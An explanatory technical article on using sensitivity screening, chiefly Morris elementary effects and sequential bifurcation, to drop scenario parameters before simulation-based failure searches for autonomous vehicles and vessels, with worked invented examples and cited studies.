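# Dropping scenario parameters by sensitivity screening before a search for failures

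## Failure search and the number of scenario parameters

Sensitivity screening reduces the number of conditions that testers vary when they search a simulation for failures of an autonomous system. The tester first does a set of runs that takes less computation than the search, to identify conditions that appear to have little influence. The tester then drops those conditions and searches for failures over the rest. Engineers do this because the computation needed for a thorough search rises steeply with the number of conditions. The risk is that a dropped condition matters in some rare combination with others, so the search misses a failure it would otherwise have found.

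Testers do much of this work in simulation because live trials are few. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) reports that American military test ranges can run only a very limited number of live trials on increasingly complex systems. A computer can repeat a simulated scenario thousands of times with small changes. Each quantity that the tester sets in the scenario, such as the position of an obstacle or the closing speed of another ship, is a scenario parameter. If we scale each of d parameters to run from 0 to 1, the possible scenarios fill a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. This cube is the parameter space, and each point in it is one possible test.

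Testers can record the outcome of a run as a margin, a continuous score of how far the run stayed from failure. A negative margin means the run failed. If a boat must stay 100 metres clear of other traffic and never comes closer than 130, its margin is 30 metres. A failure indicator records only whether the run failed, with 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else, so a near miss and a run that stayed far from failure both count as 0. Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019), in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, derive their pass-or-fail scores by putting thresholds on continuous measurements of this sort. As they increased the drift in the simulated vehicle's navigation, the borders drawn from pass-or-fail scores blurred until the whole parameter space counted as border, while those drawn from the continuous measurements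 did not move.

A failure region is a connected set of parameter values at which the system fails, and its volume is its share of the parameter space. A system can have several such regions, far apart and with unrelated causes. Boundary mapping locates the border between success and failure by choosing each new run based on the results so far. Some testers want to go further and make a completeness claim, which states that the search has found all failure regions above a stated size in a stated parameter space. Without that size and space, "we found all the failures" has no definite meaning.

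### Boundary mapping with RAPT

The Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) is a practical application of boundary mapping. Engineers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built it to plan tests of uncrewed vehicles. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018) reports its use at naval testing facilities to find the conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour in underwater vehicles.

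The tester first chooses which elements of a mission to vary, over what ranges, and how to score the vehicle. An early study by Mullins and colleagues varied six parameters: the east and north coordinates of three square obstacles in a 2-kilometre area that an underwater vehicle had to cross and recross before its battery ran out. A later mission had 18, including the start time (which set the tide), the opening and length of a time window for transmitting data, the positions of five obstacles and a no-go area, and the order in which the vehicle was to visit its survey areas.

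RAPT then simulates a first batch of random scenarios and fits a surrogate model to the results. The surrogate is a statistical approximation that takes little compute and predicts the outcomes of scenarios not yet simulated. RAPT draws many candidate scenarios, uses the surrogate to estimate how informative each would be, simulates the most promising ones, refits the surrogate, and repeats until the budget runs out.

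Mullins tried two surrogates. One is a Gaussian process, which gives every point a predicted score and an uncertainty that grows with the distance to the nearest finished run. It favours candidates where the predicted score is steep and the uncertainty high. The other is simpler and coped better with large numbers of runs. For a candidate x it looks up the k nearest finished runs and computes

M(x) = σ(x)^a · δ(x)^b

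where σ is the variance of the scores of those runs, δ is their mean distance from x, and the exponents a and b set the balance between the two. The value is high where neighbouring runs ended differently, which suggests a border in between, and where those neighbours are still some way off, so that there is something left to learn.

After the last run, RAPT groups the scenarios by type of outcome and matches each with its nearest neighbour of a different type. The test engineer mostly wants the pairs that lie close together, because these are almost identical scenarios on either side of a border between outcome types. In one pair from the 18-parameter mission, which an engineer is unlikely to have written by hand, the vehicle stopped trying to get past a barrier sooner when the transmission window was slightly shorter. This left it enough fuel to finish its tasks, and it then returned home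 through the no-go area.

Nobody knows how much of the border RAPT's search found on the 18-parameter mission, because Mullins had no independent knowledge of where the borders were. He therefore could not measure coverage as he had on artificial test functions, and even a long list of boundary pairs does not show that the search found the whole border. He did compare a million runs from RAPT's search with a million from a design that spreads its runs evenly. RAPT's runs were about 10 per cent closer to a border on average, and they produced the rarer outcomes more often.

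*Adaptive Simulation-based Training of AI Decision-makers using Bayesian Optimization* (2017) also used Gaussian-process surrogates, in this case to tune an AI-controlled dogfighting agent in simulated air combat. The standard method proved unreliable because the results of aerial combat are so volatile. Results also change abruptly at a failure border, so there is some reason to be cautious about what a smooth surrogate predicts between two distant runs.

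### Why more parameters cost more

The simplest way to map failures is to test every point on a grid. With 10 values for each parameter, this takes 100 runs for two parameters, 1,000 for three and 10^d for d. The 18-parameter mission would need 10^18 runs, so a million runs would cover only one trillionth of the grid.

Adaptive search does far better than a grid, but it still needs more runs for each added parameter. On an artificial function with two parameters, Mullins found that the nearest-neighbour search converged in under 1,000 runs. On a similar function with three parameters, it took more than 10,000 runs to cover 90 per cent of the border, by which point the other methods had covered about half as much. Two functions are too few to establish a rate of growth. However, Mullins and colleagues had concluded a year earlier that the Gaussian-process version beat evenly spread sampling,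 but that the number of cases needed still grew exponentially with the number of parameters.

Part of the reason is that the border gains a dimension with every parameter. It is a curve when there are two parameters, a surface when there are three, and an 11-dimensional sheet when there are 12. The rest of the reason is that a surrogate predicts a new run from its neighbours, and in many dimensions there are hardly any neighbours. If a tester spreads 10,000 runs evenly over the parameter space, a box that contains one run on average must fill 1/10,000 of the space. With d parameters, each side of the box is then (1/10,000)^(1/d) of a parameter's range, which is 0.01 for two parameters and about 0.46 for 12. The nearest run may therefore differ from the candidate by almost half the range of several parameters at once, which makes its outcome poor evidence about the candidate's.

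Parameters with no effect at all also harm the search, since they add to the distance between runs but give the surrogate no useful information. Mullins tested this by adding up to ten inert parameters to his three-parameter function while keeping the budget at 10,000 runs. The share of runs that landed near the border fell by about 90 per cent, and the adaptive search did little better than spreading the runs evenly. He then had the program estimate each parameter's importance from the finished runs and shrink the axes of the unimportant ones, so that two scenarios differing only in those counted as near neighbours. With that correction the loss was about 15 per cent. He suggested that removing the inert parameters from the search might work better still.

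That is a good argument for dropping parameters, but the experiment was an easier test of the idea than real testing would be. The ten added parameters were designed to have no effect anywhere in the parameter space. A parameter that has no effect in most scenarios but decides the outcome in a few would also receive a low estimate of importance, and the experiment included no such parameter.

Random sampling behaves differently from all of this. If the tester draws every parameter uniformly and independently, each run lands in a failure region of volume v with probability v, and the chance that N runs hit it at least once is

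1 − (1 − v)^N

The number of parameters does not appear in the formula. Adding a parameter that has no bearing on a failure region leaves the region's volume unchanged, because the region extends across that parameter's whole range. Each further condition that must hold for the failure to happen shrinks the volume. A tester who only wants to hit a region once therefore doesn't need to drop any parameters. But a single failing run gives the tester only the d parameter values at which the system failed, and doesn't show which of them mattered or how far the region extends.

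### An example: a vessel avoiding traffic

An invented case with a known answer can be used to check screening methods. An uncrewed surface vessel has to avoid other traffic, and the tester varies 12 independent scenario parameters, x1 to x12, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Four of them affect whether the vessel fails: closing speed (x1), visibility (x2), crossing angle (x3) and sun bearing (x9). The vessel fails only in two regions of the parameter space.

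| Failure region | The vessel fails when | Volume | Random runs for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x1 is above 0.8 and x2 is below 0.25 | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 | 59 |
| B | x1 is in 0.3 to 0.5, x3 is in 0.6 to 0.7 and x9 is in 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002 | 1,497 |

Region A is the expected failure, a fast approach in poor visibility. Region B is less obvious and could represent a ship crossing at a particular angle and a moderate speed, just where the low sun dazzles the vessel's camera. Sun bearing (x9) affects whether the vessel fails only when closing speed and crossing angle both lie in the ranges given for B, which happens in 2 per cent of scenarios.

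Random runs alone can support a modest claim of completeness, namely that every failure region with a volume of 0.002 or more has probably produced at least one failing run. A deterministic system can have at most 500 separate regions of that size or larger, since 500 of them would fill the parameter space. The chance that N random runs miss at least one is therefore at most 500 × 0.998^N, which drops below 5 per cent at 4,601 runs. Deciding whether two failing runs belong to the same region takes further runs between them. Estimating the volume of region B to within about 10 per cent takes about 50,000 runs. All of these figures would be the same with 40 parameters.

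Having 12 parameters makes mapping the borders impractical, because a full grid needs 10^12 runs, which would take a single computer about 32,000 years at one second per run. A tester who already knew the four relevant parameters could drop the other eight and run a grid of 10,000 in under three hours. Dropping x9 as well would reduce the grid to 1,000 runs.

The tester does not know which four parameters are relevant and uses screening to find them. The screening might use elementary effects, which measure how much the output changes when one parameter moves by a set step and the others stay fixed, or total indices, which give the share of the output's variance that involves a given parameter. Parameter x9 is likely to look weak by either measure because it seldom makes any difference. But if the tester drops x9 by fixing it at 0.5, the search can no longer reach region B, however many runs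 it uses.

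## Choosing the parameters, ranges and output to screen

If nobody lists sun bearing (x9) as a parameter before the first screening run for the surface vessel, the simulated sun stays at the simulator's default position. This has the same effect as fixing x9 after a screening, except that a reviewer has no low score to question. A listed parameter can still get a misleadingly low score if the tester chooses a poor range, distribution or output, or mistakes random variation for an effect.

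### The parameter list

Regulators sometimes supply part of the parameter list. UN Regulation 157, which came into force in January 2021, governs the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, which do all of the driving for part of a journey. Such a system must not cause any collision that a skilled and attentive human driver could have prevented. The regulation uses three traffic scenarios to determine which collisions are preventable in this sense: another vehicle cuts in ahead, the vehicle ahead moves out of the lane and reveals an obstacle, or the vehicle ahead brakes. A few parameters describe each scenario. The cut-in parameters are the starting speeds of both vehicles, the gap between them and the sideways speed of the vehicle cutting in. The braking parameters include the leading vehicle's starting speed, final speed and average deceleration.

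The regulation does not explain this choice. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), de Gelder and Op den Camp tested whether so few parameters are enough. They extracted 362 cut-ins, 819 cut-outs and 482 cases of hard braking from drone recordings of German motorways, and simulated each with ten starting gaps, from 0.2 to 2 seconds of travel time. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths, while a model of a human driver controlled the vehicle under test. They then replaced the recorded paths with simplified ones built from a few parameters, and checked whether each run's pass or fail result stayed the same.

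They did this for four driver models and three definitions of failure: a collision, a time to collision below 1 second, and a braking-difficulty score of 0.8 or more, where anything above 1 means that braking can no longer prevent a crash. To measure agreement they used two proportions. Recall is the share of the original failures that the simplified scenarios reproduced. Precision is the share of failures in the simplified scenarios that were also failures in the original. The F1 score combines them:

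F1 = 2 · recall · precision / (recall + precision)

It equals 1 when the two versions agree on every failure, and it is close to 0 when either proportion is close to 0. Low recall is the more serious problem in a failure search because it means the simplified scenarios miss failures.

In the braking scenarios, the parameters that follow the regulation did poorly, mainly because they missed many failures. Five numbers fitted to the recorded speeds did best in every case. In the cut-ins, adding the other vehicle's acceleration improved agreement, while leaving out its sideways speed and treating the lane change as instantaneous usually made agreement much worse. In the cut-outs, an instantaneous lane change made almost no difference when the scenario included acceleration, but with constant speeds it led to F1 scores near zero for the two driver models that brake earliest. These models had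 only 21 and 23 collisions in 8,190 runs, so a few different outcomes could change their collision scores a lot.

The right list of parameters depends on the system and on the definition of failure, so a list that worked for last year's system needs checking again. High agreement can also mean little when nearly every run has the same result. One driver model failed two of the three criteria in 4,819 of the 4,820 braking runs, and every simplified version got a perfect score on those two criteria. De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend that the regulation require a justification for the chosen parameters. The European Union also sets parameters for the traffic scenarios used to approve fully automated vehicles, so the same question arises there.

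This kind of comparison can only detect lost information if the recordings contain it. The drone data consist of vehicle movements, so they cannot show whether glare or rain should have been on the list. Yet the regulation, published by the UNECE (the UN's economic commission for Europe), includes fog, rain, shadows and sunlight as possible disturbances in its definition of operational safety. Adding the sun bearing, x9, to the list only helps if the simulator models glare. Otherwise x9 will score zero however dangerous the sun is at sea.

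*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. Specialists who know the software start by listing everything that might affect each source of uncertainty, such as the distance at which a sensor detects an obstacle. If experiments leave a factor in doubt, the engineers keep it or run more experiments.

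### Ranges

A range that is too narrow can hide an effect completely. If the tester limits sun bearing to between 0.25 and 1, no run can land in region B, and x9 has no influence on the failure indicator. *Matlab/R workflows to assess critical choices in Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Noacco, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2019) gives a milder example, using a model that predicts river flow from rainfall. The lower part of one parameter's usual range gave only poor predictions. Cutting that part off lowered the parameter's score considerably, because the rest of the range gave a mixture of good and poor predictions throughout.

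A range can also become too narrow after the screening. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, an entry in an online register of vehicle regulations, gives the original speed limit for automated lane-keeping systems as 60 km/h. The register's page on later amendments, *UN R157* (2022), records the adoption of a proposal to raise the limit to 130 km/h. A screening run only at speeds up to 60 km/h would not show which parameters matter at 130 km/h.

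Making every range very wide is also risky, because it can make failures harder to find. Suppose the tester triples the range of sun bearing by adding angles at which the sun cannot reach the camera. The dazzling band shrinks from a tenth of the range to a thirtieth, and region B's share of the search space falls by two thirds. A random search then needs about 4,500 runs for a 95 per cent chance of hitting region B, up from 1,497.

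Widening one parameter's range can also lower the scores of the others. Suppose the margin is the sum of two independent parameters with equal ranges, so that each explains half of the variance. Variance grows with the square of the range, so doubling the first range changes the shares to 80 and 20 per cent. The second parameter now looks much less important, although its effect on the system has not changed. In *A Sensitivity Analysis Approach for Evaluating a Radar Simulation for Virtual Testing*, Ngo, Bauer and Resch (2020) let the power lost within a car radar system vary from 0 to 20 decibels, and its high score made them suspect that the upper limit was too large.

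Noacco and colleagues advise choosing a range that covers every feasible value and no infeasible ones. This takes judgement. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, written for European food-safety assessors, acknowledges that sensitivity analysis in general requires it. BMW's engineers take their ranges from the conditions in which the system will operate.

Noacco and colleagues also suggest repeating the analysis without the runs that perform worst. When they removed the worst tenth, one parameter's score fell. This makes sense in hydrology, where a terrible prediction may come from unrealistic parameter values. A tester looking for failures should be much more reluctant to remove such runs, since they may be the failures.

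### Distributions

A sensitivity score is an average over the scenarios that the screening might draw, so common scenarios count for more than rare ones. With uniform distributions, 10 per cent of scenarios have the crossing angle needed for region B, and sun bearing can decide the outcome in 2 per cent of all scenarios. If the distributions instead match the vessel's usual route, and only 1 per cent of encounters there have that angle, the share that sun bearing can decide drops to 0.2 per cent. x9 then scores lower even though the sun dazzles the camera just as easily. On a route across a busy ferry lane, where half of all encounters might have that angle, the share rises to 10 per cent.

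Khatun, Litagin and colleagues (2023), in *Scenario-based Parameter Boundary Reduction Approach for Highly Automated Driving Vehicles*, screened the parameters of a simulated lane change in front of a vehicle approaching from behind. The speed of the vehicle behind ranked first when they drew the scenarios from real traffic, but the speed of the car changing lanes ranked first when they drew them uniformly. With the largest sample, all four formulas they tried gave this reversal. This is weak evidence that the distribution affects the ranking, because they applied the formulas to the same runs, the scores were close together, and the real-traffic data lacked one of the four parameters.

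*Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) points out that correlations between parameters also matter. Werling and colleagues give the example of rain, which shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and also makes the road slippery. Treating rain and road grip as independent would make this dangerous combination appear too rarely.

For a failure search, the uniform distribution is usually the better starting point, because it gives conditions that are rare in service as much weight as common ones. Operational frequencies are better for estimating how often the system will fail in service. A tester who has both distributions can keep any parameter that scores high under either.

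### The output

Sensitivity formulas need one number per run, but a simulation usually produces a long record, such as the distance to the nearest ship each second. In two invented ten-minute runs, a vessel must stay 100 metres clear of other traffic. In run 1, the nearest ship is 1,000 metres away except for 10 seconds at 50 metres. In run 2, it is 500 metres away throughout.

| Output | Run 1 | Run 2 | What it can hide |
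|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance over the run | 984 m | 500 m | A short period of danger |
| Worst value (shortest distance) | 50 m | 500 m | Whether the run broke a limit that changes with conditions |
| Margin (shortest distance minus 100 m) | −50 m | 400 m | A rare failure among large but harmless differences |
| Failure indicator | 1 | 0 | How close a successful run came to failure |

The mean makes the failed run look safer. The worst value and the margin differ only by a constant here, so they give every parameter the same score, but the scores would differ if the required clearance depended on speed. The failure indicator records exactly what the tester cares about, but it gives little information when failures are rare, as do measures that use only the failing runs. For example, a set of 500 random runs has a 37 per cent chance of containing no failure from region B.

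Ngo and colleagues had to make this choice with their radar simulation. A car drove a figure of eight in front of a stationary radar, and an algorithm grouped the radar's detections to locate the car. They defined the error at each moment as the distance between the algorithm's estimates from simulated and real radar data. Because their method accepted only one number per run, they did the analysis three times, using the minimum, mean and maximum error.

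The ranking changed with the output. Power loss scored relatively highly for the mean and maximum errors, while an adjustment to the probability of detection had a relatively large effect of its own on the minimum error. The strength of the car's radar reflection had the smallest effect of its own on the maximum error. A tester who cared about the worst moments but screened on the minimum error would have used the wrong ranking. Ngo and colleagues concluded that they could not neglect any of the six parameters, because all had strong interactions. With only 390 runs, the exact order is uncertain.

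Noacco and colleagues found an even clearer split in their river model. Two parameters that control soil moisture had the most influence on the average flow, while the three that control how quickly water reaches the river had the most influence on how much the flow varied. If they had screened on the average alone, they could have dropped all three parameters that most affected the variation.

A continuous output can also mislead. Khatun and colleagues screened on time to collision, and the gap between the vehicles had a sensitivity score of almost zero. Yet when they varied the parameters and looked for collisions, the range of gaps they considered safe shrank from 0–80 metres to 64–80 metres. They do not discuss the discrepancy. A likely reason is that time to collision, which is the gap divided by the difference in speed, becomes very large when the vehicles travel at almost the same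 speed. Those harmless runs may have accounted for most of the variance. Capping the output, for example by recording every time above 10 seconds as 10 seconds, would reduce this problem.

### Random variation between runs

Many simulators add random waves, sensor noise or movements of other traffic. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, and two runs with identical parameters but different seeds can end differently. If the margin varies between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, and the tester averages n independent runs at each of two parameter values, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of

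σ · √(2/n)

If σ is 10 metres, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 14 metres, so it cannot reliably reveal an effect of 5 metres. Averaging over 20 seeds at each value reduces the standard deviation to about 3 metres. Using the same seeds at both values can reduce it further if the simulator then produces the same waves and traffic.

Repeats only help at the parameter values where the tester makes them. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data for a sensor's detection distance y. In their formula, a is the sideways offset of an obstructing vehicle, b its orientation, c the speed of the car with the sensor, and ε random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each factor is either low (−1) or high (+1):

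y = 3 + a − 2b + 3c − 2bc + ε

A fourth factor, rainfall, has no effect. The first design starts with all factors low, raises one at a time, and repeats each of the five combinations 20 times, for a total of 100 runs. It shows no significant effect of orientation (b), and more repeats would not have helped, because the two terms that contain b cancel out when c is low. When c is high, turning the vehicle from its low to its high orientation changes y by 8 units. A second design detects this effect in 96 runs by testing all 16 combinations six times each.

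Even a good design cannot prove that a parameter has no influence, because noise can always hide a small effect. Noacco and colleagues estimate how large a score can be by chance by adding a dummy parameter that the model ignores. They could not distinguish three of the five real parameters from the dummy with 1,000 runs, but one of those three clearly scored higher than the dummy with 3,000.

Averaging over seeds can also hide a failure. If a scenario fails with one seed in 20, 20 repeats have a 36 per cent chance of showing no failure. The tester should therefore record the worst margin and the share of failed runs as well as the average.

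### Checklist before the first run

1. List every condition that might affect the system, and note which ones the simulator cannot model. Give a reason for each condition left out.
2. Set each range to cover the values possible in operation, and look again if the operating limits change.
3. Use uniform distributions for a failure search, and check the ranking against operational frequencies if they are available.
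4. Define a margin for each type of failure, cap it where extra safety no longer matters, and save the failure indicator from the same runs.
5. Repeat some scenarios with different seeds to measure the noise, and use the result to decide how many repeats to make.
6. Write down the rule for dropping a parameter before looking at the scores, and keep any parameter that remains in doubt.

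## Screening with Morris elementary effects

The simplest screening method changes one parameter at a time from a single baseline scenario. It can miss interactions, as it missed the effect of orientation in the artificial sensor data of Werling and colleagues. The lecture slides *Experimental Design for Simulation* have a similar example from a game of capture the flag, in which neither a player's speed nor stealth seems to matter when changed alone.

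Max Morris published a remedy in 1991, in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*. He still changed one parameter at a time, but repeated this from many random starting points. At some of these points the player is already stealthy, so speed makes a difference. *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models* (Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli, 2007) described the method as still rarely used, but *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most widely used screening method.

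### The elementary effect

Let f(x) be the output of a run with parameter values x = (x1, …, xd), for example the margin. The elementary effect of parameter i at the point x is

EE_i(x) = [f(x1, …, xi + Δ, …, xd) − f(x)] / Δ

where Δ is the step, a fixed share of the parameter's range. If the tester lowers the parameter instead, Δ is negative. Suppose that raising visibility by two thirds of its range increases the margin from 120 to 160 metres. The elementary effect is 40 / (2/3) = 60 metres, which is how much the margin would grow over the whole range if it kept growing at the same rate.

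### Building a trajectory

A trajectory is a chain of d + 1 runs in which every parameter moves exactly once. The tester builds it on a grid with an even number p of equally spaced levels per parameter, from 0 to 1. The usual step is

Δ = p / [2(p − 1)]

With four levels, the possible values are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the step is 2/3. This step pairs 0 with 2/3 and 1/3 with 1, so all four levels come up equally often.

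1. Draw a random level for every parameter and simulate that scenario.
2. Put the parameters in random order.
3. Move the first parameter by Δ, upwards from the lower half of the levels or downwards from the upper half, and simulate again.
4. Leave that parameter at its new value, move the next one, and continue until every parameter has moved once.
5. Divide the change in output at each move by the step, with its sign.
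6. Repeat the whole procedure r times, with a new starting point and a new order each time.

Here is one trajectory for three of the surface vessel's parameters, with invented margins.

| Run | Closing speed | Visibility | Crossing angle | Margin | Elementary effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 120 m | |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 160 m | Visibility: 40 / (2/3) = 60 m |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 70 m | Closing speed: −90 / (2/3) = −135 m |
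| 4 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 66 m | Crossing angle: −4 / (−2/3) = 6 m |

The chain saves runs because runs 2 and 3 are each part of two comparisons. r trajectories take r(d + 1) runs and give r elementary effects for each parameter. For the vessel's 12 parameters, ten trajectories take 130 runs. Getting the same number of effects from separate pairs of runs would take 240.

If the tester wants to reflect operational frequencies, the levels can be quantiles of each parameter's distribution instead of equal divisions of its range.

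### Mean, mean absolute value and standard deviation

The tester summarises the r elementary effects of each parameter with three numbers:

μ = (1/r) Σ EE

μ* = (1/r) Σ |EE|

σ = √[Σ (EE − μ)² / (r − 1)]

Morris used the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the effects. Campolongo and colleagues added μ*, the mean of the absolute values, because effects with different signs, as in the second row of this table, can cancel out in μ.

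| Elementary effects | μ | μ* | σ | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2, +2, +2, +2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | The same effect everywhere |
| +2, −2, +2, −2 | 0 | 2 | 2.31 | An effect that changes direction |
| 0, 0, 0, +8 | 2 | 2 | 4 | A strong effect in one place |

In the second row, the positive and negative effects cancel, so μ is zero even though the output changes every time the parameter moves. A tester who ranked parameters by μ alone would put this one last. The standard deviation would reveal the mistake, since four deviations of size 2 give √(16/3) = 2.31, but the tester would then have to consider two numbers for every parameter. The mean absolute value gives a usable ranking by itself. It loses the direction of the effect, so it makes sense to compute μ as well, which takes no extra runs.

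The third row matters most in a search for failures. A tester who stopped after three trajectories would have seen only zeros. With 29 zeros and one effect of 8, μ* falls to 0.27, while σ is still 1.46. A parameter with a low μ* and a much larger σ probably has a few strong effects among many weak ones, so the tester should look at the individual effects before dropping it.

Absolute values cause a different problem if the simulator includes random variation. Morris wrote for deterministic models, in which a parameter with no effect scores exactly zero. In the earlier example of variation between seeds, the difference between two single runs had a standard deviation of about 14 metres. Dividing by a step of 2/3 raises this to about 21 metres. If the variation follows a normal distribution, a parameter with no effect will get a μ* of about 17 metres. Sharing seeds between runs or averaging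 over several seeds can reduce this value, but adding trajectories does not, because absolute values cannot cancel.

### What a large standard deviation means

If a parameter has the same effect everywhere, its σ is zero. A large σ means that the effect varies across the parameter space. The output may respond nonlinearly to the parameter, so that the effect depends on the parameter's own starting value, or the parameter may interact with others, so that the effect depends on their values.

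Both can produce exactly the same elementary effects. Take two invented outputs on the four-level grid:

- **Curvature:** y = 6·x1·(1 − x1). A step from 0 to 2/3 has an effect of +2, and a step from 1/3 to 1 has an effect of −2.
- **Interaction:** y = 2·x1 if x2 is above 0.5, and y = −2·x1 otherwise. The effect of x1 is +2 or −2, depending on x2.

With equal numbers of positive and negative effects, both outputs give x1 a μ of 0, a μ* of 2 and the same σ. The three scores therefore can't distinguish the two cases, but the difference matters when deciding which parameters to drop. In the first case, x1 affects the output on its own and x2 is irrelevant, while in the second, fixing x2 would hide half of x1's possible effects.

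The σ values of the other parameters can sometimes show whether curvature or an interaction causes the large σ of x1. An interaction needs at least two parameters, so if x1 alone has a large σ, the cause is curvature. In practice, several parameters usually have a large σ at once, and then this comparison helps little. The tester can also sort the effects of x1 by its starting value. With pure curvature, every step between the same two levels has the same effect. If those steps have different effects in a deterministic simulator, there must be an interaction, although this doesn't show which other parameter is involved.

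### Choosing the number of trajectories, levels and step

Testers commonly run between 4 and 15 trajectories. That may be enough to find parameters with a strong effect across most of the space, but it is a small sample for deciding that a parameter is safe to drop. In *Dynamic Sampling Strategy for Morris' Method of Elementary Effects*, Henze, Rußer and colleagues (2022) recommend at least 30 effects per parameter and warn that testers easily overlook influential inputs when they compute too few. For the surface vessel, 30 trajectories take 390 runs.

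More levels give a finer grid, but the tester needs more trajectories to visit them. With four levels, the tester needs fewer trajectories, but the gaps between levels are wide. No level lies between 0.1 and 0.2, where sun bearing (x9) must be for a failure in region B.

The step size is a compromise. A step of 2/3 picks up broad trends but can jump across a narrow dip in the margin to a point where the margin is the same. A step of 0.1 that starts near the dip is more likely to cross only one of its edges and so detect it, but most small steps start elsewhere. Small steps also magnify random variation. A step of 0.1 would raise the 21 metres calculated above to about 141.

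### Radial designs and adaptive sampling

In a radial design, the tester returns to the starting point after each move instead of continuing from the new one. Each starting point therefore has d further runs, each differing from it in one parameter. The design still takes r(d + 1) runs. The starting points need not lie on a grid and can come from a method that spreads points evenly over the whole space, which avoids the gaps between levels. All d effects from a starting point share its run, so a bad simulator result there spoils all of them, whereas a bad run in a trajectory spoils at most two.

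Some screening designs let the tester reuse the simulations for a fuller analysis. Saltelli, Campolongo and Cariboni (2009), in *Screening important inputs in models with strong interaction properties*, introduced one for models with strong interactions. With a large enough sample, the same simulations also give accurate estimates of variance-based measures.

All of these designs spend equal effort on every parameter. That is wasteful if the purpose is to decide what to drop, because keeping an uninfluential parameter only slows the search, whereas dropping an influential one can put a failure region out of reach. Sohier, Farges and Piet-Lahanier faced this problem in *Improvement of the Representativity of the Morris Method for Air-Launch-to-Orbit Separation*. They studied the risk that a space launcher collides with the aircraft that releases it, and had too many uncertain factors for a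 quantitative analysis. According to Barbedienne and colleagues, their variant of the Morris method computes additional elementary effects for the parameters that score low, which makes it less likely that an influential parameter is dropped, without adding runs for the rest.

Henze and colleagues also choose the number of effects separately for each parameter, but their rule depends on whether the score has settled. After M effects, they compare the current mean absolute value with the previous ten:

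ε² = (1/10) Σ (μ*_(M−l) − μ*_M)² / (μ*_M)², with l from 1 to 10

They stop sampling a parameter when its ε² falls below a threshold. They tried six settings on an artificial function with six inputs. The best setting used 18 per cent fewer elementary effects than giving every input as many as the most heavily sampled one, and the other five saved between nothing and 8 per cent. In four of the six settings, they stopped sampling the most influential input first, which left more of the sampling for weaker inputs, but in the setting that saved 18 per cent they stopped sampling the least influential input first.

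This rule can stop sampling too early in a failure search. If a parameter determines the outcome only in rare combinations, its first effects may all be zero. Its score then stays at zero and seems settled, even though the parameter needs more sampling. Strictly, the formula divides zero by zero here, so the programmer has to decide how to handle this case. The minimum of 30 effects reduces the risk of stopping too early but does not remove it.

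### Group screening and sequential bifurcation

With a hundred or more parameters, even r(d + 1) runs may be too many. Group screening reduces the number by changing several parameters together as if they were one. The tester discards each group that has no effect, then tests the parameters in the remaining groups individually. Suppose 100 parameters are split into ten groups of ten, and only two groups have an effect. One round of changes takes 11 runs for the groups and 21 for the remaining 20 parameters, or 32 in total, compared with 101 for changing every parameter separately.

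Sequential bifurcation applies this idea repeatedly to smaller groups. The tester gives each parameter a safe and a dangerous setting, then compares a run with all parameters at their safe settings to a run with all at their dangerous settings. If the output changes, the tester splits the parameters in half, finds how much of the change comes from each half, and keeps splitting any group that still has an effect. The following invented system has eight parameters, u1 to u8, and the margin depends on only two of them.

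| Parameters at the dangerous setting | Margin | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150 m | |
| u1 to u8 | 85 m | Together they cost 65 m |
| u1 to u4 | 110 m | u1 to u4 cost 40 m, and u5 to u8 cost 25 m |
| u1 and u2 | 150 m | u1 and u2 have no effect, and u3 and u4 cost 40 m |
| u1 to u3 | 110 m | u3 costs 40 m, and u4 has no effect |
| u1 to u6 | 85 m | u5 and u6 cost 25 m, and u7 and u8 have no effect |
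| u1 to u5 | 110 m | u5 has no effect, and u6 costs 25 m |

Seven runs are enough here, whereas changing each parameter separately takes nine. The difference grows quickly with the number of parameters. If only one of 128 parameters matters, sequential bifurcation finds it in nine runs, while a single Morris trajectory takes 129.

Barbedienne and colleagues list two strong assumptions that make this possible. The first is that a first-order polynomial approximates the response, so each parameter adds its own effect in proportion to its value. The second is that the tester knows the sign of every effect in advance. The signs are essential because a group's effect is the sum of its members' effects. If the tester has every sign right, no parameter can raise the margin at its dangerous setting, so a sum of zero means that every member has an effect of zero. But suppose that u4 in fact raises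 the margin by 40 metres at its supposedly dangerous setting, exactly cancelling u3. The run with u1 to u4 at the dangerous setting then has a margin of 150 metres, and the tester discards all four, including the two strongest parameters in the system.

Some parameters are dangerous at neither end of their range. Sun bearing (x9) endangers the surface vessel only between 0.1 and 0.2, so comparing 0 with 1 misses the effect. Higher closing speeds are more dangerous in region A, but region B lies at moderate speeds.

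Interactions cause a failure that is harder to notice. Suppose that u3 and u6 reduce the margin by 40 metres when both are at their dangerous settings, and have no effect otherwise. With u1 to u4 at their dangerous settings and the rest safe, the margin stays at 150 metres, so the tester discards the first half. The tester then halves the second half and correctly finds u6, but has already discarded u3. If the tester now fixes u3 at its safe setting, u6 has no effect either, and the search will never produce the dangerous combination. The tester gets no warning, because u6 appears to explain the full 40 metres.

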